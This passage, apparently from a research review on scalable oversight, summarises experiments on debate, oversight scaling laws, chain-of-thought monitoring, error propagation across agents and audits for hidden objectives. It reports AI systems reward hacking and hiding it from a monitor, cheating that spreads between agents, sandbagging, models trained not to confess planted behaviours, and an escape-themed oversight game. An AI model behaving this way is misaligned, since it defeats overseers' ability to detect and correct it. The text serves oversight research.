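*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest help an overseer can get, a conversation. People answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. Nobody had to divide the questions into parts, so the gain isn't evidence for decomposition.

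Ought tested whether a problem can be divided among people who each contribute a small piece of work without knowing the wider problem. For example, participants worked in a relay to solve a programming puzzle, or judged an argument about a film review one step at a time. In an update from the winter of 2018, the organisation called this approach, factored cognition, "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that participants could learn to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, given more practice and more time per question, but it suspected that the experiments hadn't yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

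EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, tested the idea on GPT-3, a 2020 model. The researchers gave it nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 and asked it either to answer immediately or to write out each step first. In a third version, it wrote no steps but answered after a run of blank spaces, which gave it as many extra passes through its layers as the written steps would have.

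| Depth of nesting | Answer at once | Answer after blank spaces | Written steps | Share of written steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 13.90% | 66.35% | 33.78% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 2.75% | 39.45% | 59.28% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 1.45% | 17.20% | 79.61% |

Writing out the steps made right answers four times as common at depth 1 and eleven times as common at depth 3. The blank spaces didn't help, so the gain came from what the model wrote and not just from the extra computation. But each step used the result of the one before, so a single mistake often carried through to the final answer.

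The method did worse when each question branched into several. When GPT-3 evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions, splitting the work raised its accuracy from 2.8% to 22.0% at depth 1 but only from 0.0% to 0.9% at depth 3. On multiple-choice word problems, where guessing scores 20%, GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% whether or not it saw worked solutions. EleutherAI attributes this to the worked solutions leaving out the hard part, deciding what to calculate.

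Current models can do this arithmetic easily, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. EleutherAI also tested amplification rather than judging. It measured how well a model could answer in pieces, and no overseer had to decide whether to believe the model's answers.

### Debate with human and model judges

Most debate trials create a gap between debaters and judge by letting only the debaters read a story. When Julian Michael and colleagues tried this with human debaters in 2023, human judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong one. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without help.

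The gains are large, but the task suits debate. A debater can support a claim by quoting the story, and the judge can assess a short quotation without reading the rest, much as the reviewer of the payment change could look up a version number. Trials like these barely test how debate handles obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play an overseer and an adversary in four games, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

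P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9%. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating each model's general ability to its rating in each role. From these they estimated the chance of successful oversight when the adversary's general ability is 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
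| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a planted fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so debate's much higher figure overstates its advantage over the rest. More encouragingly, on three of the four question sets, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

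The estimates already allow for several stages of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. The calculation multiplies the stages' chances of success, so five stages that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed 59% of the time. Multiplying is right only if the stages are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that real stages may depend on one another, which could make errors either grow or shrink. For instance, if the first overseer passed a blind spot on to every later one, all five stages would fail. The calculation therefore assumes weak coupling between rounds of checking, not between parts of a network.

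### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor (a person or another model) can read it. This text should be informative because a signal passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how much a model can compute before it has to write something down. A long calculation therefore has to pass through the text, as GPT-3's did. If the text carries everything that one stage of reasoning needs from the last, it works like the single temperature reading for room B in Simon's building, and the monitor could check the reasoning stage by stage without examining the network's internals.

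A model can do a lot of computation between one token and the next, which its written reasoning may not show. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Gemma gave no written reasoning. When they ran the same search on models that do, they found many behaviours whose cause a reader couldn't easily predict from the reasoning, including some where the reasoning was misleading.

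Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and colleagues found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised hard, the models kept cheating but their reasoning no longer showed it. Vaid also cites a 2026 study that found a similar effect when training penalised only the final actions, and the effect carried over to new tasks. Developers who want to rely on written reasoning therefore have to be careful about what else they train for.

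In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 in words. The descriptions suggested that Opus thought it was being tested 4% of the time on real coding sessions, and more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten evaluations, Opus never mentioned being tested in its text.

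On an evaluation about blackmail, the possibility of a test came up more often in the text than in the descriptions, probably because the researchers described only 50 tokens of each long response. So a monitor reading only the text or only the descriptions would have missed something. Since nobody can observe what a model really believes, these figures are better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often Opus knew it was being tested.

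### Errors that travel along a pipeline

Developers increasingly split work among several AI agents that send each other messages. This gives an overseer natural places to check, but only if a problem in one agent's work doesn't change what the others do.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out chains of arithmetic in which later stages depended on earlier results. They planted one fault at the first stage and counted the later stages that went wrong. The average count across four kinds of fault rose from 0.93 in three-stage chains to 4.67 in seven-stage chains.

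Most of this increase comes from the length of the chain, not from errors growing with distance. The worst faults spoiled every later stage they could reach, which was one in the shortest chain and five in the longest, and the average was about 93% of that maximum in both cases. Chen and colleagues call the growth partly structural, since a wrong number in a chain of sums has to make the next result wrong.

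The kind of fault mattered more. When a calculation tool failed, Claude did the sum by hand and always recovered. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right final answer 30% of the time. It never recovered from corrupted information, conflicting results from other agents or a stage that acted too early, and trying again reproduced the error. When the researchers presented the same sums as a loan application, Claude still never recovered from these three faults, and its recovery rate after a tool failure dropped to 70%. A procedure for restoring correct values appeared to contain the damage, but mostly because the researchers had supplied those values.

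This dependence can help an overseer. If she checks each stage of a seven-stage chain against the input it received, only the faulty stage fails, and fixing it fixes the rest. But she could mislead herself by treating the stages as separate evidence. If the first stage produces a wrong number and the six later stages handle it correctly, all six pass her check, but their agreement isn't evidence that the number is right.

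A team of agents can also lose a correct answer when it combines its members' work. Chen and colleagues cite a study of difficult science questions in which at least one agent in a team was right 95.5% of the time, but the team's final answer was right only 87.4% of the time.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In arithmetic, errors spread because the sums depend on each other. Vaid studied agents whose tasks did not depend on each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents had instructions to report such problems and not to write code just to pass the test. In some conditions, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

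Most of the 17 experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are results from several of them.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a cheat that the automatic check accepted | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, which is excellent by the usual standard of oversight. But judging each submission correctly was not enough to prevent further cheating, since 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated, nearly always with the reviewer's rejection next to it.

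With no example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents still cheated when Vaid told them that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. A shared instruction can therefore lead several agents to misbehave, even if they never see each other's work.

Suppose an overseer asks three agents for solutions and trusts the result if all three agree. If each has a 7% chance of cheating and the chances are independent, all three cheat about three times in 10,000. If each has read the same accepted cheat, each one's chance of cheating is 94%, and all three cheat 83% of the time (0.94³). The agents' weights are identical in both cases and never change during the experiment, so the coupling comes entirely from what they read, and a more modular network wouldn't obviously have reduced it.

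Passing only a short note between agents removed most of the effect of seeing an earlier cheat. When agents worked on two problems in the same conversation and the second problem's record was empty, 70% cheated on the second if the first record had shown an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over for the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This gives some support to the idea that text can insulate one stage of work from the next.

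Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted a single cheat. Within three more rounds, the share of agents cheating on that problem rose from 11% to 30%. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

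The spread also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different for other work.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it's unclear how much they influenced one another.

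### Audits for hidden objectives

The most direct tests of access to internals have been auditing games, in which one team plants a secret in a model and another tries to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these errors from documents describing an invented research paper. The resulting behaviors ranged from trivial, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to harmful, such as avoiding telling users to see a doctor.

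*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the model's objective. The team that failed could only talk to the model. The other three also had its weights and training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on the data.

Auditors did worse in a harder game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They had access to both text and activations and had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified only one model correctly, or two once they could also train the models.

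Games between human teams are slow and can't be replayed once the secret is known, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the auditor. They made 56 versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet bias against AI regulation. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

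With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools all used text only. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the target and returned the results. The best tool had the target continue passages of plain text, and it raised success to 58.0%. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that used activations helped with only some targets. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models given the more effective training against confession. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the targets began admitting to faults they didn't have.

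The results for the bias against regulation show how a tool can help a lot and still not be worth using. In one group of models, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with sparse autoencoders, and in 15 with each of two text-only tools.

The agent sometimes had useful information and failed to use it. When one target had learned to write code that passes tests without solving the problem, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Results like this partly reflect the limits of the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model. A better auditor might have followed up on those features.

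### Models that describe activations

Methods such as parameter decomposition divide a network into parts and then explain the parts. A newer approach uses an activation oracle, a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in plain English, then answers the question. The oracle takes in whole activations, so nobody has to decide which neurons or directions belong together.

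In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used internals. Across three kinds of secret, the oracle beat every earlier tool that used internals, and it matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three.

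A correct answer from an oracle may reveal little about the network. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. The overseer would then learn nothing she couldn't have learned by reading the text.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need no question. One model writes a short description of an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and both learn to reduce the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. They report the result as

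share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

which would be 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the descriptions capture things that affect behaviour. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but it almost always gave an even one if its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward. The descriptions mentioned the reward, although Opus never did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned the edited text back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often.

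But nothing in the training requires each claim in a description to be true, and many are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this on 40 conversations. A monitor model compared the true description of an activation with descriptions of other activations, and picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four claims made false, it picked the right one only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An overseer could learn roughly what an activation is about from such a description, but should be slow to believe any single claim in it.

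This may be enough for an investigator, who can treat a description as a lead and test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a model built the way Marks and colleagues had described. With descriptions of the model's activations, the agent could find the hidden objective without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when the agent could search the model's original training documents, the search worked well by itself and the descriptions added nothing.

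### Did access to internals beat text?

Access to a network's internals seems to help an overseer less when the overseer can already get more from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess facts about writers, such as their age group or native language. Under almost every phrasing of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself. Its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't report. But a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better than Qwen from the writing alone, which left less for the descriptions to add.

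Karvonen and colleagues found no gain from access to internals in their 2026 study. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with another model and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions, and the result was the same with predictors from two other companies. The descriptions of the model's internals usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

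| Study | Task | Which did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues (2025) | Extract three kinds of secret | Internals matched or beat text on two of three |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Identify planted behaviours in 56 models | Text |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Find one model's hidden objective | Internals, unless the auditor could search the right training documents |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Guess facts about a writer | Internals for a small model, with less to gain for a strong reader |
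| Karvonen and colleagues (2026) | Predict the effect of changing a prompt | No difference |

In the last of these results, Opus 4.8 was predicting the behaviour of two far less capable models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B. But scalable oversight is about the opposite case, where the overseer is weaker than the model and may not see what the model's text implies. Qwen reading about its own activations is closer to that case, but not the same. It's quite possible that internals matter more as the overseer falls further behind the model, but a fair test would need a weak auditor and a strong target.

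### Which trials varied the network?

None of these trials compared a more separable network with a less separable one or measured coupling between the parts of the networks it used, so success or failure in a trial does not show how separable the network was. EleutherAI varied the written record, and Vaid varied what agents could read about each other's work. Chen and colleagues varied the fault and the length of the chain. The debate trials varied the help a judge received, and the auditing trials mostly varied the tools.

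Activation-describing models come closest to refuting the claim that inspecting a network helps an overseer only if the network is decomposable. They helped an auditor find a hidden objective without anyone dividing the network into parts, but the auditor didn't check whether the network would have been easy to divide. Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to separate, because narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a dangerous tendency that developed gradually in ordinary training could be more spread out and harder to find.

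Their 56 models could also be used to run the missing experiment. The researchers built them all from one network and the same set of 14 behaviours, but used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess to them. Auditors' average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% on the hardest. Some aspect of the training caused this difference, but nobody knows whether coupling was part of it. The models are public, so a researcher could measure how far each planted behaviour can be removed without disturbing anything else, and check whether the more separable ones are easier to audit. The analysis would have to allow for differences in what the models write, since some of the text-only tools work best on models that learned their behaviour from documents.
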